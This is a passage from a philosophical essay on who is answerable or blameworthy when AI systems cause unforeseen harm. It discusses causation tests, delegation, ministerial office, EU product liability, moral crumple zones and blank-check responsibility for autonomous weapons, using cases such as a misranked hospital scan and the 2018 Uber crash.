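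A causal test can therefore show that someone was involved without showing that her involvement matters morally. Beckers adds the condition that the agent believed she could avoid being responsible by acting differently. The radiologist did not believe this, because she had no reason to think any other order was safer. On his definition, she caused the delay but was not responsible for it. He also limits the definition to responsibility for the consequences of an action. He notes that a captain can be responsible for what happens on her ship without having caused it.

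### How people decide whom to blame

Psychologists have found that ordinary blame also begins with a causal question. According to *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014), someone who notices an event that violates a norm asks whether an agent, meaning a person or a group, caused it. If she finds no agent, she may be angry, sad or worried, but she does not blame anyone. If she finds one, she asks whether the agent acted intentionally. If he did, the amount of blame depends on his reasons, and if he did not, it depends on whether he should have prevented the event and whether he could have.

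In this model, even a modest causal contribution is enough for people to ask about intention. In cases like the late scan, where nobody meant any harm, blame depends mostly on the questions that come after intention. For example, people tend not to blame someone whose obesity was caused by a medical condition, but they may start to if they learn that a change of diet would have helped, even though his diet did not cause the problem. Malle and colleagues also cite a finding by V. Lee Hamilton that people hold those higher up in a hierarchy to stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes, and blame them more when such outcomes occur. They admit that there is little direct evidence about obligation, since most experiments describe an agent who obviously had an obligation.

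Judgments of cause may not come before judgments of blame as neatly as in the model. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, replies to Malle and colleagues that judgments of blame may be part of a process that runs in both directions and repeats. Experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* give this some support. Participants rated people who had relevant knowledge as more of a cause than ignorant people who had done the same thing. Participants could also think of more ways the knowledgeable people might have changed the result. So if the patient's family learn that the radiologist had once read an article about ranking errors, they may come to see her as more of a cause of the delay.

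People look for an agent before they blame. This supports the claim that blame without involvement makes no sense to them, but they may also find involvement where they already want to blame. Malle and colleagues point to one safeguard, which is that an accuser has to be able to say why someone deserves blame, and others can check her reasons. For example, they can check a claim that the radiologist caused the delay by asking which set of conditions needed her.

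### Involvement without fault

In *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child in an accident he could not have prevented. Williams uses the case to explain *agent-regret*, which combines sorrow at what happened with the wish that one had not been the person who did it. He says the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even a passenger sitting next to him in the cab. The passenger saw the same accident from the same distance, and it may haunt him for just as long, but it was the driver's driving that killed the child. Agent-regret therefore depends on involvement in the event, not on how badly the event affects someone.

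Williams thought that the driver's emotion is fitting because he caused the outcome, and that he will often want to make some sort of amends. But Williams did not conclude that the driver is to blame. Friends will rightly tell the driver that it was not his fault, though they would think less of him if he agreed too readily.

In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), Susan Wolf describes a virtue without a name, the readiness to take responsibility for the effects of one's acts, including effects one could not control, and to bear some of the loss they cause. A guest with this virtue who accidentally breaks a vase offers to replace it without first working out whether she was negligent. Wolf requires that the harm came from something the person did, even if inadvertently. She compares the virtue to generosity, so the host may be disappointed if the guest offers nothing, but has no right to the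 money.

David Enoch requires a looser link. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, the penumbra of a person's agency includes even the acts of her country. Enoch also draws a stronger conclusion, that a person may have a duty to make herself responsible. As Kiener explains Enoch's view, the lorry driver is not responsible for the death immediately after the accident, but he can and ought to make himself responsible for it. Enoch agrees with Williams about the regret but disagrees about what it implies.

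Trystan Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) gives the example of a squadron of autonomous drones that mistakes a village for an insurgent compound and fires on a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. The programmers never foresaw the situation, and the officer who launched the drones could not have predicted what they would do. Goetze accepts that perhaps no human is to blame. But he argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility for what their systems do, because of a special connection between their agency and the systems they design, which he calls moral entanglement.

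Goetze rejects four other ways of closing the responsibility gap because he finds them arbitrary: a scheme of legal liability, a new theory of responsibility, blaming the machines, and enforceable professional standards. A statute can make developers pay, for example, but it doesn't explain why developers in particular should. He argues that they are already involved in the harm before any authority makes them responsible for it. This applies to the engineer, even though she has left the maker and sold only her labour, but not to someone who has only read about the software.

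All four philosophers require a link to the outcome that exists before the person responds, and none of them would let the newspaper reader take responsibility for the late scan in the way the engineer can. Their agreement supports the involvement half of the commitment condition, but less than four separate arguments would, because Williams, Wolf and Enoch are all trying to explain the same reaction to someone who has harmed another by accident. If that reaction is only a useful habit that makes people more careful, all three accounts lose much of their support.

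### A cause and a prior duty

Kiener thinks the lorry driver has some responsibility even if he doesn't take it, because he caused the death and had a prior duty to guard against it, which together make him answerable. Requiring such a duty excludes the hospital cook, whose job did not include guarding against misplaced scans, and the patient, whose only involvement was turning up. It includes the director and the radiologist, and the engineer if her part of the software affected the ranking.

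Kiener bases the argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to act on a reason, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and did not, has reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Kiener extends this to duties to guard against harm. The driver had a duty to avoid hitting pedestrians, and although he did everything it required of him, he hit one. The next best thing he can do is to treat the parents with respect, which means acknowledging his part, telling them what precautions he took, and assuring them that he takes their loss seriously.

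The extension is less secure than the original idea. The father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver met his duty in full, so it is unclear what he has left to answer for. Kiener replies that the driver still failed in another sense, because his precautions were meant to prevent what happened. But this is also true of a lifeguard who does everything right and cannot save a swimmer. She did not cause the drowning, yet the family can surely ask her for an account of it. If Kiener's reasoning works for the driver, it seems to work for her too, which means that a duty can be enough to make someone answerable for an outcome they did not cause. He can accept this, since he offers his two clauses as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. In a note, he observes that anyone who drops the causal requirement will count even more people as answerable than he does.

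Most harm from AI has many contributors, and Kiener argues that this doesn't excuse any of them. In one example, Carol has designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. The philosopher Sara Bernstein holds that each person's responsibility is proportionate to their causal contribution, because she thinks people are responsible only for the part of an outcome they caused. Kiener agrees that responsibility is proportionate but rejects her reasoning, because partly causing a death is different from causing part of a death. He also says that being answerable doesn't come in degrees, so the size of a contribution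 can affect only how strongly someone is obliged to answer, and perhaps whom the victims should ask first.

He does exclude people who would have caused the harm but did not. If a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up and crash, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later, only Dan is answerable for the crash, though Carol may have to explain her backup system.

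So many people are answerable that victims cannot practically question them all, and picking a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that one of the answerable people can help by taking responsibility, though he limits who may do this. She thereby gives others permission to hold her to account, so nobody wrongs her by singling her out. On this view, her announcement creates less than Enoch supposed, because she was already answerable when she made it.

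### Handing the task to a machine

Zoë Porter considers an earlier point, the decision to use the machine. In one of her examples, David, who manages a care home, introduces robots that help elderly residents stand up. The developers worked with physical therapists to make the robots safe, and each robot adapts to its user. One day a resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. David could not have foreseen this and had no control over it as it happened.

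Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that the harm is still attributable to the people who delegated the lifting, including David, who put the robots to work, and those higher up who designed and approved the robots for it. She treats delegation as an exception to the usual requirements of control and knowledge. Attributing the harm to someone means only that it is proper to appraise him morally for it. Whether he is also to blame depends on whether he was negligent and whether the delegation served a purpose good enough to justify the risk. Relieving staff of exhausting work and helping residents to stand might well be good enough.

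Philosophers often trace responsibility back in time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the standard example of a drunk driver who cannot control his car when he crashes, but who chose to drink knowing he would drive. Porter's cases differ because the drunk driver did something wrong earlier and David, as far as anyone can tell, did not. So delegation has to connect David to the harm without any earlier fault. It has to work like sending someone on an errand, which remains yours even if you chose the messenger well. That is plausible for attributability, which is a weak claim. It would be much less plausible for blame, but Porter does not use delegation to assign blame.

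Her account also distinguishes between two people whom the NESS test treats the same. The director delegated the ordering of scans to software, but the radiologist seems to have delegated nothing, since she only received the list after other people had given the software that task.

### Answering for a post

Now suppose the hospital is public, the scan was late on a Friday, and the country got a new health minister the following Monday. On Tuesday an opposition member asks her in parliament what went wrong. She did not cause the delay, enable it or delegate anything, and she could not have prevented it, but she can't reply that it has nothing to do with her.

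British constitutional practice is fairly clear about what a minister must do when officials make mistakes. In 1954 Thomas Dugdale, the agriculture minister, resigned over his officials' handling of Crichel Down, a piece of farmland that the state had bought before the war and would not sell back to the family who had owned it. Textbooks long presented him as a minister who resigned over his officials' mistakes, although historians have since pointed out that he approved the main decision himself. Discussing the affair in the House of Commons, the home secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, said that a minister need not defend misconduct that he neither knew about nor approved of, but remains responsible to parliament for the fact that something went wrong and has to give an account of it.

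The minister is answerable even though she neither caused the outcome nor is to blame for it. She still meets the working form of the commitment condition, which counts people as involved if the outcome is linked to what they were entrusted with. One could object that this saves the condition by definition. If "involved" can mean "has the job of answering for the outcome", then saying that she must be involved to be answerable is close to saying that she must be answerable to be answerable.

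The objection is partly right. Her office makes causal involvement unnecessary, and anyone who reads the condition as a causal requirement should drop it as a condition of answerability. But office still excludes people. It excludes the agriculture minister, who sits in the same cabinet, and it excludes last week's health minister from the duty to put things right this week. It also depends on the new minister having accepted the post with its unfinished business. Unlike a campaigner who becomes "involved" in traffic merely by announcing that she is, the minister has a link to the hospital that existed before anyone asked her about the scan and that other people can check.

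Her stake in the outcome does not support the condition. She may lose her job over the delay, but only because she has to answer for it, so that risk cannot be what makes her answerable.

Under vicarious liability, a careful employer can have to pay compensation when a delivery driver she trained well runs someone over. English courts ask whether the relationship was one of employment, or something like it, and whether the wrong was closely enough connected with the work. They do not ask whether the employer was at fault or whether she caused the harm, although she usually did contribute to it by hiring the driver and giving him a van.

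A causal contribution to an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it. An employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons who had a grudge against the company published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. He could do so only because Morrisons had given him the data to pass to its auditors. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a private vendetta rather than trying, even misguidedly, to further the company's business. An employer's vicarious liability depends on a connection between the harm and work done on the employer's behalf, which is why the usual justifications include the idea that those who benefit from an activity should pay for the harm it causes.

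Vicarious liability is little help to the patient because it requires an employee who committed a wrong. The radiologist was not negligent, and the ranking software is not an employee.

### Liability for a defective product

The patient might have a stronger claim against the maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that already made producers liable without fault, and its definition of a product expressly includes software. If the hospital were in the EU and its ranking system went on sale in 2027, the patient would have to prove that the system was defective and that the defect caused him damage, but not that anyone at the maker was careless.

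A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One misplaced scan does not prove a defect, since nobody is entitled to expect a perfect ranking. Causation could be just as hard to prove, because the patient would need to show that the defect pushed his scan down the list and that earlier treatment would have prevented his injury.

The directive makes his case easier to prove in two ways. If he proves the defect, and his injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, he may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption. If it shows that he would have suffered the same injury had he been treated at nine in the morning, his claim fails even if the software was defective.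 So the directive eases his burden of proof but still requires causation.

The defect must have caused the injury, however, but the defendant's conduct need not have. If the maker is outside the EU, the patient can claim against the importer, who never saw the code. In some circumstances, he can claim against a distributor who fails to identify anyone further up the supply chain. These companies are connected with the harm through their place in that chain. Much like the minister, they are involved through a role they took on, though they also helped the product reach the hospital. An investor in the maker has no such role, and the directive gives the patient no claim against him.

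### Members of a group

Nobody would hold the nurse on another ward liable for the delay just because she works at the same hospital. But some philosophers think that belonging to a group, or taking part in a shared practice, can give a person a different sort of responsibility. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops. Young held that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, including the consumers who buy the clothes and even the workers who suffer from it. How much each person has to do depends on their position and power.

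Buddeberg applies this to the people who label data for AI systems, many of whom work in East Africa and South-East Asia on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. Most users of the systems have never heard of these workers. On Young's view, those users share a responsibility to press for better conditions, though they are not to blame for the current ones.

Buddeberg also discusses Karl-Otto Apel's claim that everyone who can take part in public argument shares responsibility for discovering common problems and helping to solve them. If that counts as involvement, the stranger with the newspaper is involved in the late scan, as is every other newspaper reader, and the commitment condition would exclude nobody.

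A defender of the condition could count membership in a group as involvement only when the member had some influence over what the group did, which would exclude the nurse and most users of AI. Or she could concede that the very general responsibility Apel has in mind does not require involvement. The second response seems better, because Apel's responsibility is a duty to join a discussion, and it would be strange to require a special connection with a problem before someone may help to discuss it. Neither response implies that the nurse is answerable for one patient's delay.

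### Involvement on paper

A person can also appear to have a strong link to an outcome while having very little influence on it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

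Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain why having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee control. The person may influence some parts of the process but not the ones that matter. She may have too little information or too few options, like someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Or she may not understand what the system can and cannot do. All of these people are involved, and some are causes under the NESS test. The commitment condition is therefore much too easy to meet to serve as a test of blame.

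People often give the example of the self-driving Uber that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself, and some months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone for much of the journey.

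The investigators named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. A county attorney decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

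Vasquez's case fits Elish's description only in part. Watching the road was her job, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least lessen the impact, so some blame was fair. Elish's idea does explain how the blame was distributed. Uber's managers had decided how the car would brake, how many people would sit in it and how closely anyone would supervise them. They were at least as involved as she was, but no criminal court examined what they did.

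The radiologist comes closer to a pure case, because there was nothing she could have looked up and seen. Suppose that after the delay the hospital adds a button to her screen, and she must click "order confirmed" before she can start reading. She is now formally far more involved, because she approves the ranking and no scan gets read without her click. But unless she has the time and information to reject a bad ranking, the click gives her no more influence over the next late scan than she had over the first. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make such checking possible. If the button makes it no easier for her to find a misplaced scan, the people who added it should answer for her click.

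## Accepting responsibility in advance without any other link

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that someone of high military or political standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever certain autonomous robots do, even if she "could not be causally linked to those actions besides this prior agreement". They call this "blank check" responsibility. If this arrangement works, the commitment condition is false, because a person could be responsible for a massacre that neither involved nor affected her.

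### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens are responding to Sparrow, who argues by elimination that armies should not use robots that choose their own ends and cannot suffer. If such a robot attacked soldiers who were clearly surrendering, he argues, nothing anyone did to it would be a punishment. Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using these robots either, but they think he has missed an option. People can connect two things just by agreeing to, as English speakers connect the word "chair" with chairs. Scapegoating connects a person with a wrong in the same way, but without her consent. Champagne and Tonkens think that connecting a person with a wrong in this way can be fair if she consents.

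Under their proposal, a president or general accepts blame and praise for whatever the robots do in war, as a non-negotiable condition of holding the office. She has to know that the robots make their own decisions and agree freely. If somebody forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the person who forced her arguably is. If nobody will sign, the robots should not go to war.

Champagne and Tonkens support this with two analogies, the first of which is medical consent. A patient who agrees to an operation takes over some responsibility for its risks, so he can't complain about a known complication if the surgeon did everything properly. But he only gives up a complaint, and nobody blames him if he gets an infection. His consent also counts because the operation is on his body, which makes him the person most affected by the outcome. His neighbour could not have accepted the risk for him.

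The second analogy is with taking up an office. As part of the post, a ship's captain accepts blame for what her officers do, even when nobody can trace a clear causal chain from her to their actions. But the post also lets her train and command them, and no navy would punish her for what happens on another ship. Like the patient, she meets the commitment condition, so neither analogy shows that consent is enough on its own.

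In several passages of the military proposal, the officer who accepts responsibility also decides to deploy the robots. On Porter's account of delegation, that decision already connects her with what they do. The blank check is therefore a counterexample to the commitment condition only if someone other than the signer decides to deploy the robots.

Champagne and Tonkens would not use a blank check for the late scan, because the ranking software has no ends of its own, and they think people can be responsible for ordinary machines by contributing to the program or switching the machine on. But if an agreement alone could make someone responsible for a killer robot, it is hard to see why it could not also make someone responsible for a list of scans.

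### Blame without fault

In 2022, Kiener objected that nobody can make herself blameworthy by saying so. Suppose the commander had good evidence that the robots would behave, and using them was the best option. She has done nothing wrong, and Kiener argues that blaming her would be unfitting on any of the main theories of blame. If blame is a negative moral judgement, there is no fault to judge. If it is an emotion such as resentment, it is misplaced. T.M. Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is to change one's relationship with her because she has damaged it, and the commander has given nobody a reason to do that. Declaring herself responsible doesn't change this, just as asking to be hated doesn't make someone a fitting object of hatred.

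Suppose instead she sent untested robots into a crowded town. She is at fault and deserves blame whether or not she signed anything. So the declaration is either powerless or redundant. The legal philosopher Antony Duff points out that a criminal conviction condemns the offender as well as recording what she did, so Kiener extends the argument to punishment.

This seems right, and it fits the earlier finding that holding office can make a minister answerable for her officials' mistakes without making her blameworthy. The blank check was meant for cases in which nobody is at fault, and in those cases it cannot make anyone blameworthy.

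### Strict liability by agreement

The law does sometimes punish people who are not at fault. For a strict liability offence, the prosecution has to prove that the defendant did the prohibited thing, but not that she was blameworthy. English judges have upheld the conviction of a butcher for selling bad meat that a vet had passed as sound. Perhaps a commander could accept this sort of liability for her robots.

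Kiener replies that strict liability is usually tolerable because the offences are fairly minor, carry little stigma and fall on those who profit from the risky activity. A conviction for killing surrendering soldiers is serious and carries stigma, and the commander is not the main beneficiary of the robots. Her consent makes this somewhat fairer, but she gives it only once, when she takes the post, and she cannot foresee what she will become liable for. After that she is in the same position as anyone else under strict liability. The army could let her decide each time whether to accept liability, but she might refuse, and the responsibility gap would then remain. Kiener concludes that making the proposal fair requires giving her more discretion, which conflicts with the need to give her less in order to close the gap.

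Champagne and Tonkens have a better answer to this objection than to the argument about blame. They can let every officer refuse responsibility for a robot, as long as the army doesn't deploy it unless someone accepts. A robot that isn't deployed creates no responsibility gap. But an officer who does accept could still be convicted of a war crime that she did nothing wrong to bring about, and she doesn't deserve the condemnation any more because she signed.

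### A power to make oneself answerable

Kiener thinks people can take responsibility at will, but only in the sense of making themselves answerable. Besides explaining herself, someone who does so may have to apologise, check on the people harmed and try to prevent the harm from happening again. Unlike giving a blank check, taking responsibility in this sense can happen after the harm as well as before it.

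His main argument starts from David Owens's theory of promising. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an *authority interest*, an interest in controlling what others are obliged to do. If you promise to drive a friend to the airport, she gains control over your obligation: she can hold you to it or release you. You have a matching interest in being able to give her that control, since it lets you meet her needs and helps the friendship.

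Kiener argues that people who suffer harm have an *answerability interest*. They want to be owed an explanation and to decide whether to insist on it. Suppose the hospital sends the patient a courteous letter as a favour, describing exactly how his scan came to be late. He now has the information, but he had no right to it and would have had no complaint if the letter had never come. Being owed an answer marks what happened to him as more than bad luck, and it gives him a say in what happens next. If a responsibility gap leaves nobody answerable, he can be owed an answer only if someone uses a power to take responsibility. The person who uses the power benefits too, because she can help someone and show the generosity that Wolf admires. Since the argument rests on her interests as well as the victim's, it doesn't support a power to make oneself punishable, which would be far too great a burden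 on her.

The second argument uses Scanlon's test, which a moral principle passes if nobody could reasonably reject it as a basis for general agreement. Gary Watson argues that a principle letting people bind themselves by promising passes this test. Kiener says the same of a principle letting people make themselves answerable, since victims gain somebody who owes them an answer and people take on that burden only by choice.

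The declaration can matter even if the patient's serious need for an explanation already obliges those who can give him one. Kiener distinguishes between a need for something and an interest in being owed it. Your neighbour may dearly want you to be obliged to paint his house, but that doesn't oblige you. The need for an explanation might create a duty to help, but such duties are usually loose, and no particular victim can claim their performance as a right. Even when there is a definite duty, a declaration can make it more precise, so the family knows whom to ask.

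The house example also raises a problem for the argument from promising. If an interest in an obligation does not create the obligation, it is unclear why an interest in having a power should create the power. Owens has an elaborate theory to explain this, but people who reject it have little reason to accept Kiener's extension of it. The argument from reasonable rejection is safer because it depends only on who would have grounds to object.

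Since using the power is usually optional, Kiener admits that it may narrow the gap without closing it. He thinks people sometimes have a duty to use it, such as when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility. He also thinks institutions may make taking responsibility a condition of certain posts. This is fairer than requiring a commander to accept punishment, because having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden.

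### Why Kiener requires involvement

Kiener does not extend the power to everybody. His argument for limiting it has roughly this form:

1. People can make themselves answerable for a harm because this serves the answerability interests of those who suffered it.
2. So a person has this power only if she can satisfy those interests, at least in some basic way.
3. To satisfy them, she has to be able to explain what happened and to respond meaningfully to the people harmed.
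4. Only someone who was involved in developing or using the system can do both.
5. So only someone who was involved in developing or using the system can make herself answerable for the harm it causes.

The involvement doesn't have to be enough to make her responsible already. If it were, there would be no gap for her to fill.

Enoch also denies that people can take responsibility for things wholly unrelated to them, but he treats the requirement of a link as a separate condition. Kiener tries to derive this requirement from the purpose of taking responsibility. If the derivation works, it supports the involvement half of the commitment condition without relying on how people feel about the lorry driver.

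Kiener grades involvement by proximity and relevance. *Proximity* is how close a person's conduct was to the outcome in time or space, and *relevance* is how important her contribution was. The radiologist was very close to the delay but contributed little except by following the protocol. The engineer worked on the software long before the scan, but her part in the delay was important if she wrote the code that scores signs of bleeding. The director falls between them in proximity, and her decision to buy the system was highly relevant. The more proximity and relevance a person has, the more likely she is to satisfy the family's interests, and the more valuable it is for her to take responsibility. These measures help determine which of several involved people should come forward, but not who has the power to take responsibility.

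Premise 4 is the weak point, because being able to explain a harm neither requires nor guarantees involvement in it. Accident investigators can often explain a crash better than most of the people who built the car, and the engineer who wrote only the code for printing the hospital's logo knows nothing useful about the ranking. So premise 4 depends on the claim that an uninvolved person can't respond meaningfully. Kiener supports this claim by saying that victims might understandably see a stranger's offer as unrelated to them, an insult, or an attempt to distract from those who ought to come forward.

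### Whether an insulting offer can bind

Even if the patient's family would find the stranger's offer insulting, the offer might still bind him. Families would also react differently. If everyone at the hospital had refused to speak to them, they might be glad that anybody had offered.

A promise can be binding even if it is insulting. Suppose a rich uncle promises to pay his niece's rent in a way that makes it plain he thinks she can't manage her own life. He has to pay if she accepts despite the insult. If she refuses, he owes her nothing because she refused, not because he insulted her. The insult is a good reason to require the victim's acceptance, but not to require the speaker's involvement in the outcome.

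The worry about distraction has a similar weakness. It may well be wrong of the stranger to draw attention away from the director, and if so, he ought not to make the offer. But the offer could still take effect, because people can bind themselves by promises they should not have made.

Scanlon's test doesn't support the step either. Kiener thinks that people could reasonably reject a principle that let anyone take responsibility for a harm, however remote they were from it, because a stranger's doing so would be arbitrary and could be insulting. But victims would have little reason to reject a principle under which a stranger's offer binds him only if they accept it, since they could turn down any offer that offended them.

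A better argument for an involvement requirement is that an answerable person has to account for her own decisions. The family can ask the director why she bought the system without arranging a second check, and the radiologist why she kept to the order of the list. They can't ask the stranger anything like this, because he made no decision about the scan. He could pay for the patient's care, as anyone can pay another person's debt if the creditor agrees. He could also find out what happened and tell the family, but he couldn't give another person's reasons as his own.

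This argument doesn't depend on anybody's feelings, but it supports a slightly different limit from Kiener's. The new health minister can answer for the delay because of her office. The commitment condition includes her, but Kiener's wording excludes her because she neither developed nor used the ranking system.

### Two mobs and five responses

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, reply to Kiener and extend the blank check from military robots to all autonomous ones. They start with two scenarios. In one, somebody else switches on a robot, it kills several people, and a mob blames you even though you had nothing to do with it. In the other, you want to switch the robot on yourself. People are afraid of it, so you win them over by publicly promising to answer for anything terrible it does. It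 kills several people, and a mob blames you. They say the blame seems far more justified in the second scenario.

It does, but this time you switched on the robot as well as vouching for it. We have to separate the two to find out what the vouching contributes. If you switch on a dangerous robot without telling anyone, you seem at least as blameworthy as if you had made the promise. But if you vouch on television for every robot in the country, and the next day a company that has never heard of you switches one on, it would be bizarre to blame you for what that robot does. So most of the difference between the two mobs comes from your having switched the robot on, which is an ordinary form of involvement.

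Champagne and Tonkens then classify five responses to harm by autonomous robots. In one, *pretence*, people treat the robot as if it could be blamed and punished. They reject this as mock justice and compare it to the hanging of a pig, dressed in new clothes, in Falaise in 1386. The other four differ in who proposes that a person should answer for the harm, and when they propose it.

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
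|---|---|---|
| The person offers | Blank check | Martyr |
| Others impose it | Framing | Scapegoat |

They think framing and scapegoating are unjust because the victim never agreed. A martyr agrees, but too late. Their example is a well-meaning Hollywood celebrity who asks to go to jail for the genocide in Darfur. A decent community would turn him away, perhaps with counselling or a medal. They add that martyrs can't be relied on to come forward, and that even when one does, the harm has already happened.

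This is a good argument against punishing volunteers, but Kiener was not proposing to punish anyone. If the engineer goes to the patient's family and offers to explain what her code did, they do her no injustice by listening. Under the classification, she and the stranger with the newspaper both count as martyrs because they speak up after the harm, whether or not they were involved in it. Champagne and Tonkens reply that if someone can be connected with a robot's specific act, the robot was not truly autonomous and the ordinary rules apply. But the engineer could have helped write the software without controlling any particular ranking, and Kiener has that weaker kind of link in mind.

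Champagne and Tonkens also argue that the person who signs may deserve blame. She knows that an autonomous robot could do harm, even if she can't know that it will, so they think we can call her negligent or reckless if it does. But then her recklessness explains the blame, and someone who switched on the same robot without signing anything would have been just as reckless. The reply is therefore open to Kiener's objection that the declaration is redundant when there is fault.

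### Whether the signature is itself a link

The more important part of the reply concerns causation. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard had said that moral responsibility requires, among other things, a causal connection between a person's decision and its effects. In 2013, Champagne and Tonkens suggested that we might drop any such requirement in the case of automated warfare. Ten years later, they say that the blank check only *weakens* it. Nobody may activate a robot until a human has vouched for it, so if that person had refused, the robot would never have acted. On their new account, scapegoating, not the blank check, abandons the causal requirement altogether.

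This gives up the claim that made the blank check a threat to the commitment condition. Champagne and Tonkens still deny that any *other* connection is needed between the signatory and what the robot does. But if the robot stays off without the signature, the signatory has enabled the harm it does, and enabling is a form of involvement.

One might object that she had no link to the robot until she signed, and that the commitment condition excludes people only if it requires a link they had before taking responsibility. That requirement was slightly too strict. It was meant to stop people from meeting the condition merely by announcing that they take responsibility. Her signature is different because it released the robot, and it would have enabled the harm just as much on a form that didn't mention blame. So the condition should require a link other than the claim of responsibility itself.

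Champagne and Tonkens also limit vouching to cases where the agent that acts can't bear responsibility itself. On their view, nobody can become responsible for what the Pope does tomorrow by saying that she is, because the Pope is already responsible for his own actions. But a robot's inability to bear responsibility doesn't explain why one particular human should. In their new version, the explanation is that she let the robot act.

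### If the robot would have run anyway

The signatory's refusal prevents the harm only if nobody else would have signed. Suppose ten generals in a ministry are willing to sign. One does, and the robot kills civilians. If she had refused, another general would have signed, and the robot would have done the same. Champagne and Tonkens's claim that the harm would not have happened without her is false in this case. Yet it would be odd if she could escape responsibility by pointing out that her colleagues were just as willing.

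The NESS test gives a better answer. Her signature, the rule that one signature is enough, and the operator's readiness to follow the rule together guaranteed that the robot would start. Without her signature, the other two would not have guaranteed it. The second general never signed, so his signature can't replace hers. She therefore helped cause the activation, even though her refusal would not have prevented it. Champagne and Tonkens would do better to rely on the NESS test than on the claim that nothing would have happened without her.

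Now suppose the ministry has already ordered the launch and wants someone to reassure the public at the press conference. It asks a retired general, who has no say in the launch, to declare that she accepts full responsibility. Her declaration plays no part in starting the robot, because other factors already guarantee that it will start. This is the blank check in its original form, where a person's only link to the outcome is her agreement to be responsible for it.

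She does not become blameworthy for the killings, since Kiener's argument about fault applies fully to her. But her words may still count as a promise. If she told the public that she would attend any inquiry and press the ministry for answers, people who relied on this can demand that she do it, and blame her for breaking her word if she doesn't. They still couldn't expect her to give reasons of her own for the launch, because she didn't launch the robot.

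### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard defend a similar idea, which they call a *moral gambit*. *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a reply to them, summarises it as a rule that armies may use an autonomous weapon only if some human accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. Only people who design, develop or deploy the weapon may do this. They go ahead knowing that it is unpredictable but hoping that nothing goes wrong.

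Taddeo and Blanchard object that the original blank check makes people responsible in name only, because of their rank rather than their decisions. For the same reason, they deny that the gambit can come with a job. Each person has to accept it voluntarily, and someone who decides on deployment can accept it only if she is free not to use the weapon. They also require armies to give her safeguards, such as training in how the system works and a record of how it was developed. Even then, they allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill. With a lethal weapon, she would be gambling with other people's lives, and her willingness to take the blame doesn't give her the right to do that.

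Everyone who can take the gambit is involved in the outcome, so the gambit is not a counterexample to the commitment condition. It also avoids the worry about the general at the press conference. But Taddeo and Blanchard want the gambit to support blame, which brings back the problem of fault. Their safeguards are meant to ensure that people deploy a weapon only when they understand it and have good reason to use it. The better the safeguards work, the less likely it is that a person who followed them was at fault when something went wrong. She can still owe an explanation, but she doesn't deserve blame just because she was willing to accept it.

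Kiener (2022) only assumed that there was a responsibility gap, to see whether people could close it at will. He rejects that assumption in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*. He still accepts that people have the power to take responsibility, which he also discusses in his 2025 book about Williams's lorry driver. Even without a gap, this power lets one of many answerable people come forward as the person to ask.

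DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department centre for security studies, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap for a different reason: any accountability gap created by AI results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology. If somebody chose negligently, she is already at fault, and accepting responsibility in advance would be redundant. But this probably doesn't cover every case, since nobody was careless over the late scan. Perhaps the hospital should have decided in advance who would answer for such delays, but doing so would not have put anyone at fault for this one.

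### The stranger's announcement

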